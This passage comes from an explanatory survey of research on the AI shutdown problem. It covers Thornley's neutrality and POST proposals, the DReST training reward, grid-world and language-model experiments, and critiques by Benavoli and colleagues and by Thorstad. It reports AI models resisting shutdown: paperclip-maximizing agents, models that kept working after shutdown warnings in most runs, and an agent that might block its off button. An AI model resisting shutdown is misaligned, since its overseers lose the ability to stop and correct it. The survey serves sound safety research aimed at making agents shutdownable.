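|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length and allows shutdown because it is better at both lengths. This works like the goal–obstacle rule, with lengths in place of time steps. If there are more than two options, the agent picks at random among those it doesn't rank below another, as in the lottery over undominated policies.

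Neutrality doesn't determine whether the agent resists shutdown when resisting is better for some length. For example, the agent might see surviving after it resists as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to make ten paperclips in the second step. Thornley expects such agents to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. An agent might also block its shutdown by accident, by building a factory on top of the off button. Thornley recommends having several ways to shut it down.

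To show that these agents can be useful, Thornley derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*. Roughly, the agent adds up its expected utilities for the different lengths and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose it can either earn its user $1 in the first step or invest, which earns nothing in the first step and $3 in the second if the agent is still running. Taking the $1 is worth 1 for a one-step run and 1 for a two-step run, a total of 2. Investing is worth 0 and 3, a total of 3, so the agent invests.

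The agent's preferences are incomplete, so it could be exploited by a money pump. Thornley proposes training it to make plans and stick to them. He says it doesn't matter whether philosophers consider this rational, as long as it is possible.

### Training agents to be neutral

The training method uses a reward called DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent plays the same small task many times and can't remember earlier rounds. In round i, a coin of value c earns it

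λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here a is the number of earlier rounds with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, repeating the first round's length in round 2 multiplies the reward by 0.95, and switching multiplies it by 1.05. Because the agent can't remember which length it chose, it can't alternate on purpose. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can.

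Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tested this on simple agents that each learned to navigate a single grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 with new layouts. Each grid had coins and a button that delayed shutdown. Agents trained with two different algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 on a neutrality scale where 1 is an even split between two run lengths. They also collected about three quarters of the coin value available in runs of the length they had chosen. Agents trained with an ordinary reward collected a smaller share, probably because randomizing reduces overfitting.

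A later post, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, Qwen chose the longer run 99.5% of the time and Llama 79%. After training on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, both models chose the longer run about half the time, even on new kinds of task.

The more important test used prompts unlike the training ones, in which the model could give something up to make a later shutdown more likely. On average, Qwen's probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. A neutral agent would never make this trade, so the training only partly worked. Llama also became reluctant to influence its shutdown when doing so was better for every length. It may have learned to leave shutdown alone rather than to be neutral about it. All the questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers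 have not yet tested the method on language models that carry out long tasks.

### Two other views of the shutdown problem

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also argue that safety requires incomplete preferences, but they mean the human's. In their model, a robot tries to serve a person whose preferences it must learn, and can either act or leave the decision to her. If she is rational, the robot always stays under her supervision. If her rationality is limited, it stays under her supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what she wants.

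If she is forced to choose between short and long, which she can't rank, she may say "short" today and "long" tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look less than fully rational to the robot, although she has made no mistake. The robot therefore has less reason to defer to her. Letting her answer "incomparable" avoids this.

For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic rule instead of gaps, so that an instruction to shut down takes absolute priority over the task. The rule can't make the agent indifferent to when it stops, but it doesn't need to, because no amount of success at the task can outweigh the instruction. They acknowledge that this priority is hard to learn from preference data, because whether a person wants the agent to shut down depends on what she has just told it.

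Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the problem is as hard as this work assumes. He considers only cases where an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and argues that the usual arguments for expecting agents to resist shutdown need further assumptions. An agent may prefer to keep running when nobody objects, but prefer to stop once someone asks it to. Similarly, his dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that continuing would do harm.

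Thorstad is also cautious about the experiments. Jeremy Schlatter and others tested 13 models, and the three most capable kept working after a shutdown warning in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for the third, Grok 4. Thorstad points out that no harm was at stake in the task, and that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

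Thorstad's argument about requests works for an agent that cares at least a little about what people want, but POST is a safeguard for agents that don't care at all. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects such agents has to argue for that separately, because an agent could fail to do everything people want and still heed an urgent warning of catastrophe. A designer may still want a safeguard against much smaller harms, which Thorstad's paper doesn't address.

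Thorstad also objects that POST makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can press a button that gives it three extra steps, enough to collect many more coins. A POST-trained agent presses it only half the time, however many coins are at stake. The usefulness score doesn't measure this loss because it compares the agent only with others that had the same amount of time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that an agent that always pressed the button would prefer longer runs and might therefore resist shutdown.

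Random choice should disappear in realistic settings if Thornley is right that every option there leaves every trajectory length possible. But a neutral agent still wouldn't use resources merely to keep itself running, even if its owner wanted it to. The owner would have to protect it from early shutdown herself, or train it to treat damage that causes early shutdown as bad in itself.
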